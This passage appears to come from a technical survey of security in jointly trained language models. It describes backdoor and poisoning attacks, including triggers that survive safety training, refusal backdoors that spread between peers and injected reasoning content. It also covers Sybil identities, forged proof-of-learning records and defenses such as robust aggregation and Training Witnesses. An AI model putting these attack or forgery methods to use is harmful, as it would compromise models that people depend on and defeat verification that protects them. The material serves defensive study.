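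The same pattern appeared in experiments that didn't use a German-speaking model, including one with an image classifier, and with a more worrying trait. A model trained on examples of cheating on tests, under an instruction that invited cheating, gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When only 20% of the examples in a training set of the same size were poisoned, the figure was 15.7%.

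A coordinator who tests one contributor's data in isolation could therefore miss the poison. In a joint run, clean data from honest contributors might supply the contrast that activates it. This is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues trained each model in one place and only fine-tuned existing language models. The effect was also strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison, and a broad mixture of web text is less likely to do so.

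### Combining updates so that outliers count for less

A plain average lets one extreme value move the result as far as it likes. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Three rules appear often in the literature:

- The **coordinate median** takes the middle value for each weight separately.
- **Krum** selects one contributor's whole update, the one closest to its neighbors. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) defines it for n contributors, of whom at most f are malicious, with n at least 2f + 3. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and the lowest score wins.
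- **Centered clipping** starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result, and shortens every update that lies more than a distance τ away from it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, A and B. Four honest contributors send the updates (5, 2), (6, 3), (4, 3) and (6, 1), and an attacker sends (−40, 30). Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbors. The update (5, 2) has a squared distance of 2 to each, so it scores 4. The other honest updates score 6, and the attacker's scores 5,474. For centered clipping, let v be (5, 2) and τ be 5.3. The attacker's update is 53 away from v, so the rule shrinks its deviation to a tenth.

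| Rule | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four honest updates | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| Average of all five | −3.8 | 7.8 |
| Coordinate median | 5 | 3 |
| Krum | 5 | 2 |
| Centered clipping, one pass | 4.3 | 2.76 |

All three rules come close to the honest average, but the attacker can still influence the result. For example, the attacker can put the median anywhere between 5 and 6 by sending a moderate value for weight A, and can repeat this every round.

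Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects every rule that looks at each round in isolation. However long training continues, the attackers can keep the model's error above a floor proportional to

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where δ is the malicious fraction, σ² measures the noise in honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The remedy is for each contributor to send a running average of its gradients. If everyone in the 17-contributor example sent the mean of 100 rounds, the honest scatter would shrink from 0.01 to 0.001. The attacker's steady push would still be 0.01, ten times larger than the scatter and much easier to detect.

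In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues combined centered clipping with random checks, in which some participants recompute others' gradients, and banned anyone caught cheating. They used this protocol to train ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million weights, even though nearly half of the participants were malicious.

All of these rules assume an honest majority. If three of the five contributors above were malicious, they could set the median to any value. Protection also weakens well before that point. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound on the squared error of a slightly modified Krum, as a multiple of the variance among honest updates. The multiple is

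$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

For 17 contributors, it is 6.4 with one attacker and 54 with eight.

### When honest contributors differ

Robust rules limit the influence of unusual updates, so they work best when everyone draws on similar data. Suppose Clara has the only electrical wiring manuals in the home-repair project. For a weight that matters only for wiring, she sends 0.5 and the other nine contributors send 0. Averaging the updates gives 0.05, so the model learns a little about wiring, but taking the median gives 0, so the model learns nothing about it.

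Karimireddy and colleagues observed this in an experiment without attackers. Half of their handwritten digit images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and the rest to the other eight. With the coordinate median or Krum, the model learned only the two common classes. They warn that language data is likely to cause similar problems, because much of what a model has to learn is rare.

Some disagreements look like attacks. *Vision Paper* (2026), an overview of open problems in joint fine-tuning, compares a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. The two may send indistinguishable updates, and no existing method can tell them apart. A coordinator could compare everyone's updates with those of a small trusted group, but that group would then decide which opinions are acceptable.

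Open projects avoid much of this problem by giving participants the data. Gorbunov and colleagues require all participants to have access to the same dataset. Lidin and colleagues make a similar assumption when they scale all updates to the same size, since under that assumption honest updates should already be about equally large. Hospitals that train a model together because each sees different patients can't make this assumption.

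### When one attacker has many names

An attacker can defeat the assumption of an honest majority by using false identities. In an average Covenant-72B round, someone with nine of the 17 accepted accounts would have controlled more than half of the update. Gauntlet might have caught nine copies of one update, but an attacker willing to train separately for each account would have needed only 72 B200 chips, nine times the hardware expected of one participant, and could have rented them. Gauntlet's higher rewards for combining chips under one name would do little to deter an attacker who isn't motivated by money.

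Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that participants register in advance, perhaps with identification, which would end permissionless access. Gorbunov and colleagues offer a heuristic for admitting strangers during a run, but it works only against attackers with limited computing power. Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, propose that each account pay a deposit and prove that it runs on a separate device. These measures make false identities more expensive, but none stops a wealthy attacker. Deposits also keep out honest people with little money.

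### Experiments on jointly trained language models

Since late 2025, several groups have attacked small versions of the systems that open projects use.

**Split models.** Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, 2026) tested whether a contributor who holds only one slice of a model, as in Pluralis-8B, can plant a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on financial conversations and divided it among four machines. The attacker held the second slice and saw neither the prompts nor the answers. The model responded safely to 80% of dangerous requests without the attack, but to only 6% with the attack and the backdoor's trigger present. The loss on ordinary text barely changed, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests after further safety training.

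The attacker needed a copy of the original model. That is easy to get when a project fine-tunes a public model, but harder when a project trains a new one and no contributor sees the full weights. Pluralis's secrecy about its weights may give some protection against this particular attack.

Pluralis's own defense, *SENTINEL*, places trusted machines between the slices. They keep running averages of the signals that pass through and flag any contributor whose signals deviate too far. In Pluralis's tests, with up to 176 workers and models of up to 4 billion weights, it caught most of the strong attacks, but weak ones sometimes got through. Pluralis considers the weak attacks less important because they barely raise the loss. However, a backdoor can do harm without raising the loss much, and the tests only covered attempts to disrupt training. The method also needs an honest majority among the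 holders of each slice and an initial period with only honest workers.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studied training without a coordinator, in which 16 participants exchanged updates only with their neighbors. One attacker trained its model to refuse any request that contained a trigger word. The backdoor spread as honest participants averaged it into their models and passed it on. It was almost undetectable for 12 rounds, but by the end, the worst-affected honest participant's model refused 78% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without an attack.

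A defense called CHORUS examines how an update makes the model behave. Each recipient shows the updated model an example of a refusal and measures how readily the model imitates it, because models with a refusal backdoor imitate refusals more often. The recipients then vote on the update. A second test looks for refusal phrases that the attacker's model may have memorized. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, CHORUS reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbors from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and rejected no more than 4.7% of honest updates. An existing method, which compares the numbers in the updates, rejected over a third of the honest updates and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

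Biswas and colleagues designed both tests for refusals, so the results provide little evidence about other backdoors. CHORUS also relies on an honest majority among each participant's neighbors.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes an attack in which one of four participants in joint reinforcement learning shared correct answers with unwanted content in the reasoning. Because the score depended on the answer but applied to the whole text, training rewarded the unwanted content too. Within about 50 rounds, the honest participants' models inserted the attacker's chosen phrase almost every time. In other tests, about 90% of relevant answers contained the claim that 2 + 2 = 5, and more than half of programs loaded code from a source the attacker could control.

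One defense checks whether the shared model would plausibly have written each word. It stopped the inserted phrase and the code, but not the false arithmetic. A second defense has another language model judge each text. It also stopped the phrase and the code, and honest models eventually unlearned the false arithmetic, but the judge rejected a quarter of good, honest solutions. Neither defense stopped an attacker who made the models write needlessly long answers. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit to counter that attack. INTELLECT-2 already checked the plausibility of its contributors' words, so it probably had some protection against the cruder attacks.

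Robust aggregation doesn't help if the coordinator who applies it is the attacker. In experiments for *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the coordinator of a federated question-answering model planted a backdoor without having any of the training data. In some tests, the trigger worked 98–100% of the time.

### Privacy hides what a filter needs to see

All of the filters described above need to inspect individual contributions, which federated projects often want to prevent because updates can leak data. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) describes how a participant running part of a split model can reconstruct private training text from the signals it receives, without disrupting the run.

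Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn the sum of all updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three contributors have the updates 0.06, 0.02 and 0.10, and that their secret numbers are 5 for the first pair, 3 for the first and third, and 7 for the second and third:

| Contributor | Update | Masks | Sends |
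|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | +5 +3 | 8.06 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −5 +7 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −3 −7 | −9.90 |
| Sum | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The coordinator gets the correct mean, 0.06. But the median of the masked numbers, 2.02, is meaningless, and a malicious update would look as random as the others. This conflict between masking updates and checking them did not arise for Covenant-72B, because its training data was public and anyone could download the updates.

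Several methods provide some privacy and some protection against malicious updates, but each has drawbacks. For example, a coordinator could mask updates only within small groups and compare the groups' sums. If 100 contributors form ten groups, five attackers in different groups can corrupt half of the sums, whereas a median over individual updates withstands up to 49 attackers.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that centered clipping is compatible with secure aggregation. It needs only a sum, so contributors could clip their own updates before masking them. But a dishonest contributor could skip this step, so the project would need proof that everyone had clipped their updates.

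Onobhayedo and Oamen propose that the coordinator publish cryptographic receipts showing that it applied the declared filter to the masked updates. They have not built the system, but they estimate that it would cost $0.001 per round for 10,000 contributors and a model with 20 million weights, which is 3,600 times smaller than Covenant-72B. According to their review, earlier proofs of this kind covered only simple sums over a fixed group of participants.

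Contributors can also protect their data by adding random noise to their updates, but this makes robust aggregation harder. Under the condition in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Krum's guarantee with 17 contributors and one attacker holds only if the variance of an honest gradient is less than about 1/36 of the true gradient's squared length. With seven attackers, the limit is about 1/1,000. The total noise also grows with the number of weights. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), which introduced Krum, notes that contributors can reduce the natural noise in their gradients by averaging over larger batches, but that this takes more computation per update.

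### Which defenses have researchers tested on language models?

The rules with the strongest mathematical guarantees are hard to use on large models. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) reports that most of them need to find the direction in which updates vary most, which is impractical with billions of weights. It identifies one exception, RandEigen, which examines random low-dimensional projections of the updates. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) introduced RandEigen and tested it against seven attacks, but the largest model in those tests was BERT, with about 130 million weights.

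Huang and colleagues then tested RandEigen on newer language models, this time as a tool for a dishonest coordinator. Honest contributors put a watermark, a faint statistical pattern, into their training text so that they could later recognize a model trained on it. The coordinator used RandEigen to filter the pattern out. This removed standard watermarks, but not one that Huang and colleagues designed to have a small, consistent effect on each update. When 13.3% of the data carried that watermark, the chance of an equally strong signal in a model that had never seen the data was about 5 in 100 billion. The watermark is harmless, but a patient attacker would want a backdoor that survives filtering in the same way.

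Simpler rules have done poorly. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights while 30% of the participants were malicious. On one safety score, where higher is better, plain averaging got 52 and Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates, got 60. With a different mixture of data, plain averaging got 49 and Multi-Krum got 46. Trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight, did no better than averaging in either case. The test was harsh because each round had only three participants. Attackers would have been in the majority in about one round in five, and Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker among three participants.

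| Defense | Largest language model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet's scores and size limits | 72 billion weights, live run | Training succeeded; number of attackers unknown |
| Multi-Krum, trimmed mean | 8 billion, fine-tuning | Little or no benefit |
| CHORUS | 8 billion, fine-tuning | Stopped nearly all refusal backdoors |
| *SENTINEL* | 4 billion | Caught most strong sabotage |
| Plausibility check, judge model | 1.5 billion, reinforcement learning | Stopped some unwanted content |
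| Centered clipping with random checks | 18 million | Withstood nearly half malicious participants |

Defenses against sabotage therefore have reasonable support for models with a few billion weights. For backdoors, the best result covers one kind of behavior in fine-tuning. No one seems to have published a test of any defense against a deliberate backdoor in a large model that strangers trained from scratch. An open project could run such a test by secretly asking a few trusted contributors to plant a harmless backdoor, then measuring how often its checks caught these contributors and whether the trigger worked in the finished model.

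## Can a contributor prove that it did the training it claims?

Loss tests check an update's effect and robust aggregation checks its numbers, but neither shows how the contributor made the update. To check that, a coordinator could ask for a record of the training and repeat part of it. If Clara records that ten steps on certain forum posts took the weights from one checkpoint to the next, anyone with the first checkpoint, the same posts and a suitable chip can run those steps and compare the result with the second checkpoint.

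### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol. They had two uses in mind: settling disputes over who trained a stolen model, and checking untrusted machines in a joint run. The party that did the training is the prover, and it stores four things as it goes:

- the weights after every k steps
- a list of the training examples used at each step
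- hashes of those examples
- the settings, such as the optimizer and the step size

The prover encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes a timestamp, so that nobody can copy the record and claim to have had it first. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the starting weights. They must either look like random numbers from the declared distribution or come with a proof-of-learning of their own.
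2. It measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints, and picks the Q largest movements in each pass through the data.
3. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k training steps.
4. It compares its own result, W′, with the recorded weights, W.

The verifier accepts the record if every chosen interval satisfies

$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

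The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences, which arise even on the same chip because it may add numbers in a different order each time.

Suppose the home-repair model has only two weights and the tolerance is 0.005. In Clara's record, ten steps moved the weights from (0.80, 0.30) to (0.74, 0.33). The verifier repeats the steps and gets (0.741, 0.328). The distance between the two results is √(0.001² + 0.002²), or about 0.002, so Clara passes. Ada did no training and claims to have reached (0.76, 0.29) from the same start with the same data. Her claim is 0.042 away from the verifier's result, so she fails.

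Jia and colleagues tested the protocol on small image classifiers, which they trained for 200 passes of 390 steps each. With a checkpoint every ten steps and Q set to 5, a verifier would repeat 50 steps in each pass, or 13% of the work. They chose to check the largest changes in the weights between checkpoints because honest training tends to change the weights gradually, while a forger who takes a shortcut to the final weights has to make a large change somewhere.

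They also measured how far rounding differences move a repeated run from the original, as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. The gap was 0.1% after a single step and 96% after a whole run, even with the same starting weights and data order. A verifier therefore has to restart from a recorded checkpoint for each interval. Software settings that reduce randomness cut the 96% to 57% for one model, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy and didn't help the other model.

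The protocol is useful only if checking costs less than training and forging costs at least as much:

$$E[C_{\text{verify}}] \le E[C_{\text{train}}] \le E[C_{\text{forge}}]$$

Here E[C] is the expected amount of computing and storage required. The first inequality holds if the verifier checks few enough steps. For the second, Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who has only the final weights can't save computation by working backwards, because undoing one training step takes at least as much computation as performing it. They concluded that forgery would not be worthwhile.

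### Why forged records passed

A few months later, still in 2021, Zhang and colleagues contradicted this conclusion by publishing a forgery that took less computation than training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included most of the protocol's inventors, found that this attack worked only under certain verification settings. They also found forgeries that took much less computation and worked under all the settings they tried. By their count, honest training takes about as much computation as three runs of the model per step, while the least demanding forgery took at most one run per checkpoint interval. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, training would take at least 300 times as much computation as forging. The forged records passed even when the verifier checked every interval.

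It was wrong to assume that one fixed tolerance could separate rounding noise from false claims. In the example, Clara's weights moved by 0.067, so a tolerance of 0.005 is fairly strict. But if a record claims a movement of only 0.002, the tolerance is larger than the movement. The verifier's replay could then move the weights by 0.002 in the opposite direction and still end up within 0.005 of the recorded weights, so the comparison provides no evidence that the prover did the training.

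If the verifier lowered the tolerance until forgeries failed, some honest records would fail too. The noise depends on the chip, the software and the stage of training, and nobody can yet predict it well enough to set the tightest safe limit for each step.

Checking only a few intervals also assumes that a false record will probably contain a visible fault in one of them. This second assumption failed because the rule for choosing intervals was public and depended on figures the prover supplied, so a forger could control which ones the verifier examined. In Fang and colleagues' tests, a verifier that checked the five largest movements per pass never examined the invalid ones.

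A third assumption, which has held up so far, is that a thief cannot use the final weights to find a record in which every step is genuine but which takes less computation to produce than the original training. Fang and colleagues tried to find such a record by reordering the training data and by inventing new data, and neither worked. They could not prove that it is impossible, and they concluded that proving the whole protocol secure would require a better mathematical understanding of how neural networks learn.

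### Repairs

The simplest repair is to make the tolerance depend on the size of the movement. Fang and colleagues proposed accepting an interval only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min\left(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert\right)$$

where g is the movement in the record and g′ is the movement in the replay. With α set to 1, this also limits the direction. The two movements and the difference between them form a triangle in which the difference is the shortest side, so the angle opposite it, between g and g′, must be less than 60 degrees. This rule stopped every forgery known at the time, though its designers do not claim that it is the best possible. They also recommend that provers commit to all their data before verification starts. Different data can sometimes produce the same update, and a forger who could choose the data afterwards would have more room to invent an explanation.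 How easily someone can find such data is in dispute: Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, call for a reassessment of how strong the existing attacks are.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights and replaces the single distance with a profile of how large the differences are across all the weights. A single distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and honest replays differ by 0.001 in each, for a total distance of 0.032. If ten weights differ by 0.008 and the rest by 0.0005, the total distance is slightly smaller, at 0.030, but the largest 1% of the differences are eight times as large as in an honest replay.

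Su and colleagues set the limits by running the same honest training on ten types of graphics card. Honest work failed the check 0.055% of the time on average and at most 1.1%, even when they reused the limits with other data and cards. None of their attacks succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them while trying to change the model's behavior. The same attack got past the original proof-of-learning in at least one setting. Checking random intervals added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. But the tests covered companies that hire someone to fine-tune an existing model, not strangers who train one from scratch. The scheme also needs an honest majority on the committee of verifiers, and it doesn't address attacks on the optimizer state.

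Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, looked for a more general difference between honest and forged records. They argue that an honest record contains more information about its training data, because the data alone shaped the path of the weights. In a forged record, the final weights, which the forger already knew, partly determined the path. They write this as

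$$I(D; T) > I(D^{(M)}; T^{(M)})$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. D and T are the honest data and the honest path, and the versions marked M are the forger's.

The verifier can check a training record without seeing the training data. It creates a small set of images that would move a model along the recorded path, trains new models on them, and tests these models on real images. If the record is genuine, the created images should resemble the real data well enough for the new models to learn from them. When several people claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim of the person whose record produces the highest accuracy.

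In tests that Chang and colleagues first published in a 2024 preprint, the honest record ranked first in 10 of the 16 settings. These included all six in which the verifier invented the most images, where the honest record's accuracy was 7% to 41% higher than that of the best forgery. With fewer images, a forgery sometimes ranked first. The method did better with larger models and harder data, but the largest model tested was a small image classifier. The method is also of limited use for checking contributors because it ranks rival claims to one model, and a coordinator who has only one record from Ada has nothing to compare it with.

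*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) verifies training without repeating any of it. The prover divides its run into segments and trains a hidden mark into the model during each one, deriving the mark from a hash of the previous segment's result. The verifier only checks for the marks, which takes 1.5–10% as much work as earlier methods and reveals no data. In the paper's tests, forging a chain of marks took 1.1 to 4 times as much computing as honest training, a thin margin at the lower end. Deng and colleagues also assume that attackers want to sell the model and won't spend more on forgery than on training, which excludes saboteurs. Because the verifier never sees the data, the marks can't show that Boris used the manuals.

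### Proving which data went in

What data a model was trained on matters more to a regulator than who owns the model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data and use proof-of-learning to confirm that a developer had used no other data. A developer could train on private data first and start the record afterwards, but the check that the starting weights are random addresses this. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a statistical test detected that weights were no longer random after about seven training steps for one model and one step for the other. The proposal acknowledges that developers may not want to reveal their transcripts for commercial reasons.

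In 2023, Choi and colleagues coined the term proof-of-training-data for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. One of their methods relies on models briefly overfitting to data they were just trained on. Suppose that between two checkpoints, the loss on the declared batch falls from 2.50 to 2.44, while the loss on similar text from elsewhere falls only to 2.49. The larger drop suggests that the developer trained on the batch at that point. Gauntlet relies on the same tendency when it compares a contributor's assigned data with random data. In another method, the developer commits to the seed that determines the random choices in training, so it can't pick a convenient one later.

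These checks caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research, but the newer attack that Su and colleagues tested got past them in at least one setting.

Both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data let the prover write its own record. Under Shavit's proposal, data-center chips would log snapshots of the weights, so the owner would not control the whole record. A forger could no longer choose every checkpoint freely, because the record would have to match those snapshots. Inspectors would still need a way to check the transcript between snapshots, and Shavit worked on the proof-of-training-data methods with Choi and Duvenaud the same year. The logging is still only a proposal. It would need trustworthy firmware on every chip, and it would not cover the consumer cards that many open projects depend on.

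### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma moved the logging from the chip to a program that runs alongside the training. They published *Training Witnesses* in September 2026 and describe it as the first system of its kind to work on language models with billions of weights at a practical cost. It has three parties:

| Party | What it does | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Runs the training | No |
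| Prover | Records and replays steps on the trainer's machine | Only a small core that signs the record |
| Verifier | Checks the finished record, knowing the starting weights | Yes |

For each training step, the prover does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. The trainer performs the step, and the prover records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
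3. Only then does a random number, derived from the record so far, determine whether to check the step. In the tests, the chance was 1%.
4. If the step is chosen, the prover repeats it on the trainer's chips, using a copy of the training procedure that the trainer fixed in advance, and compares the results.
5. The prover signs the entry with a key that it never uses again and links it to the previous entry.

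The verifier then checks that the entries fit together, that the random choices followed the rule, and that the final weights match the record. It can do this on one ordinary processor core, without training anything.

Fingerprinting billions of weights at every step has to be fast, so the prover multiplies the weights by fixed random numbers, adds the products into a much smaller set of sums, and hashes those. Suppose a model has the weights 0.80 and 0.30, and the fixed numbers are 0.6 and 0.8. The sum is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.72. If a cheater raises the first weight by 0.01, the sum changes to 0.726. To hide this, they must also lower the second weight by 0.0075. Real models use many such sums, so a cheater has to alter a large number of weights to leave them all unchanged. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to only a few weights would almost certainly change at least one sum.

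The prover also hashes every short sequence of tokens in the data. A verifier who has a test question can hash it and search the record to see whether the prover trained on it. This works only for exact wording, so a paraphrased or translated question would not match.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they trained on two graphics cards, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. When 1% of steps were checked, the system almost always detected data that had been replaced, added or removed in amounts known to poison a model, including the additions that Choi and colleagues' methods tend to miss. Liu and Sharma also tried to change the behavior of a trained 100-million-weight model without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every attempt they report.

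In the data tests, the changes were spread evenly over the run. If only 1% of steps are checked, an attacker who cheats in a single step has a 99% chance that nobody checks it. All 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit in one step of a run like OPEN-1B, though one concentrated dose might not leave a lasting backdoor.

The larger uncertainty is whether the signing core is secure. Liu and Sharma's mathematical proof assumes that cryptography protects it. In their working system, the core is instead an obfuscated program, which is faster. They assume that the trainer can't imitate it, extract its code or change it without breaking the record, even though it runs on a machine that the trainer controls completely. Its first use is a leaderboard of research models, where few people may have a strong reason to take it apart. In a paid open run, every contributor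 would have a copy and a financial reason to try, and one success could let all of them forge records.

### Training in place of Bitcoin's puzzles

Bitcoin's miners compete to solve puzzles that have no other use. Some blockchain designers want proof-of-learning so that miners can train models instead. Most of these designs hold a contest on one training task. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) points out that if five equal miners compete, only the winner's work is useful, which is a fifth of the total computing. The Teutonic contest has a similar drawback, since fewer than one challenge in ten produced a new best model.

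In *SEDULity*, miners can train different parts or different models, and each part gives them a chance to add the next block to the blockchain. The contents of the proposed block affect the training computation, so a miner can't present someone else's work as its own. Cao and colleagues prove that with well-chosen rewards and checks, a miner who wants to maximize profit will train honestly. The proof doesn't cover saboteurs, who may be willing to lose money. They tested the design in simulations.

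### A transcript in many pieces

In most of these schemes, one party trains the model from start to finish and keeps the whole record. A contributor to an open run has only a fragment, which begins with weights that other people produced. Under Jia and colleagues' rules, those weights need a proof of their own, and so on back to the first round. The chance that an honest chain of proofs passes is the product of the chances for each link:

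$$P(\text{chain passes}) = \prod_{j} P(\text{proof } j \text{ passes})$$

*Covenant-72B* had about 5,500 rounds with 17 accepted updates each, or about 93,000 updates in total. In Su and colleagues' tests, honest work failed 0.055% of the time on average. At that rate, about 51 of the updates would fail even if all of them were honest, so a rule that required every update to pass would reject almost any honest run of this size.

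Judging each fragment separately during the run seems more practical. All contributors start a round from the same public checkpoint, so Clara only has to prove what she did from there. If her proof fails, the coordinator leaves out her update and continues the run. Losing 51 updates would hardly matter in a run whose validators already discarded three in ten. Anyone can check the averaging by downloading the accepted updates and adding them up.

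Even one round is awkward to repeat, because the verifier needs the contributor's optimizer state and its buffer of unsent changes. Common optimizers keep two running averages for each weight. For 72 billion weights at full precision, these averages take up 576 gigabytes, nearly 300 times the size of the compressed update. Sending them would take almost an hour and a half at 110 megabytes per second, while a round lasted about 20 minutes. A contributor could instead publish a hash of its state after every round and send the state itself only when a verifier selects it. The verifier would still need hardware like the contributor's to repeat the round.

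The hash shows that the state hasn't changed since the previous round, but it doesn't show that the state came from honest training. A contributor could have tampered with its state in an earlier round that nobody checked. Clearing the optimizer state and buffer at the start of every round would avoid the problem, but would probably make training less efficient.

Compression also makes updates harder to compare. If the 64th and 65th largest values in a SparseLoCo chunk are nearly equal, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the contributor sends, so two honest updates may list different positions. Verifiers could avoid this by comparing the full updates before compression, but those are about 146 times larger.

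Open runs also make some forgeries easier to attempt. The thief in Jia and colleagues' scenario knows the final weights and has to invent a training record that leads to them. Ada faces the same task if she downloads Clara's update and tries to invent a record that fits it. The coordinator can prevent this by having everyone publish a hash of their update before anyone reveals an update. Ada then has to commit to her update before she sees Clara's, so she can't copy it unless Clara helps her.

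If the coordinator assigned Boris the manuals and he trained on brochures instead, he is easy to catch. His record has to include hashes of the batches he used, and the brochures' hashes won't match the manuals'. If he lists the manuals' hashes anyway, replaying the training with the manuals will produce different weights from the ones he submitted.

When contributors use private data, the coordinator has no list to compare the hashes with, and a replay would expose the data to the verifier. Jia and colleagues give a formula for how much. If the verifier repeats a fraction p of the steps in each of E passes through the data, the share it can expect to see is

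$$1 - (1 - p)^E$$

A language model is usually trained on most of its data only once, so checking 1% of the steps reveals 1% of the text. A hospital with few records might train on them 200 times, and the same check would then reveal 87% of them. Chang and colleagues' method needs no access to the records, but it relies on how well a contributor's data matches a standard test set, so a hospital with unusual patients could be mistaken for a forger. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle confirm the training without revealing the records, but they would take far more computation. Even then, the hospital would have proved only that it trained on the records it committed to, and outsiders would have to trust it that the patients in them exist.

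## Can disputed training steps be settled by running them again?

Repeating every contributor's training would at least double the cost of a run. Optimistic verification avoids most of this expense by accepting work unless someone challenges it. After a challenge, the parties search for the step where their results diverged, and a referee repeats only that step. Blockchains such as Arbitrum already settle disputes about ordinary programs this way, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Verde*, which adapts the method to AI models.

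### Searching a million steps

Suppose the home-repair group hires Dmitri to train its model for one million steps. Clara repeats the run and gets different final weights. Both have a hash of the weights and optimizer state after every step. They agree about the start and disagree about the end, so there must be at least one step that they began with the same weights and finished with different ones. To find it, the referee asks both for their hashes at the midpoint. If these match, it searches the second half, and if they differ, the first half. Say the results diverged in step 700,000:

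| Question | Step | Hashes | Range left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Same | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Same | 687,500 to 750,000 |
| 5 | 718,750 | Different | 687,500 to 718,750 |

Each question halves the range of disputed steps. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, the referee needs at most 20 questions to reach a single step, which it then reruns from the agreed weights.

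Neither party may change its hashes during the search, so *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has both store them in a Merkle tree. The tree hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Changing any earlier hash would change this final one. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash within the time limit fails the audit.

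Hashing a large model after every step takes too long. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash a Llama model with 8 billion weights, so hashing it after each step of a million-step run would take almost six months. In *Verde*, trainers instead save a checkpoint less often, for example every 10,000 steps. If two trainers disagree, both repeat the 10,000 steps in which they diverged and record a hash every 100 steps. They then repeat the 100 steps in which those hashes diverged and record a hash after every step. Each trainer repeats about 1% of the run in total. The weights in the run's 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes.

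Even one step may be too much for a referee with a small computer to rerun, so the search continues inside the step, which is a known sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. The referee looks for the first operation that the parties describe differently. If they disagree about what the operation is, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, it checks which version fits the earlier hashes. It has to run the operation itself only if they agree on everything except the output, and this takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

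*Verde* guarantees the client a correct result if at least one of the trainers it hired is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts that trainer's false result. Every trainer does the whole job, so the client pays for it at least twice. Srivastava and colleagues have an auditor repeat the run only when the client is suspicious. That costs less, but a client whose model has a well-hidden backdoor may never become suspicious.

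### Why honest computers disagree

A search that compares hashes works only if honest parties get exactly the same numbers, and parties using different chips usually don't. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

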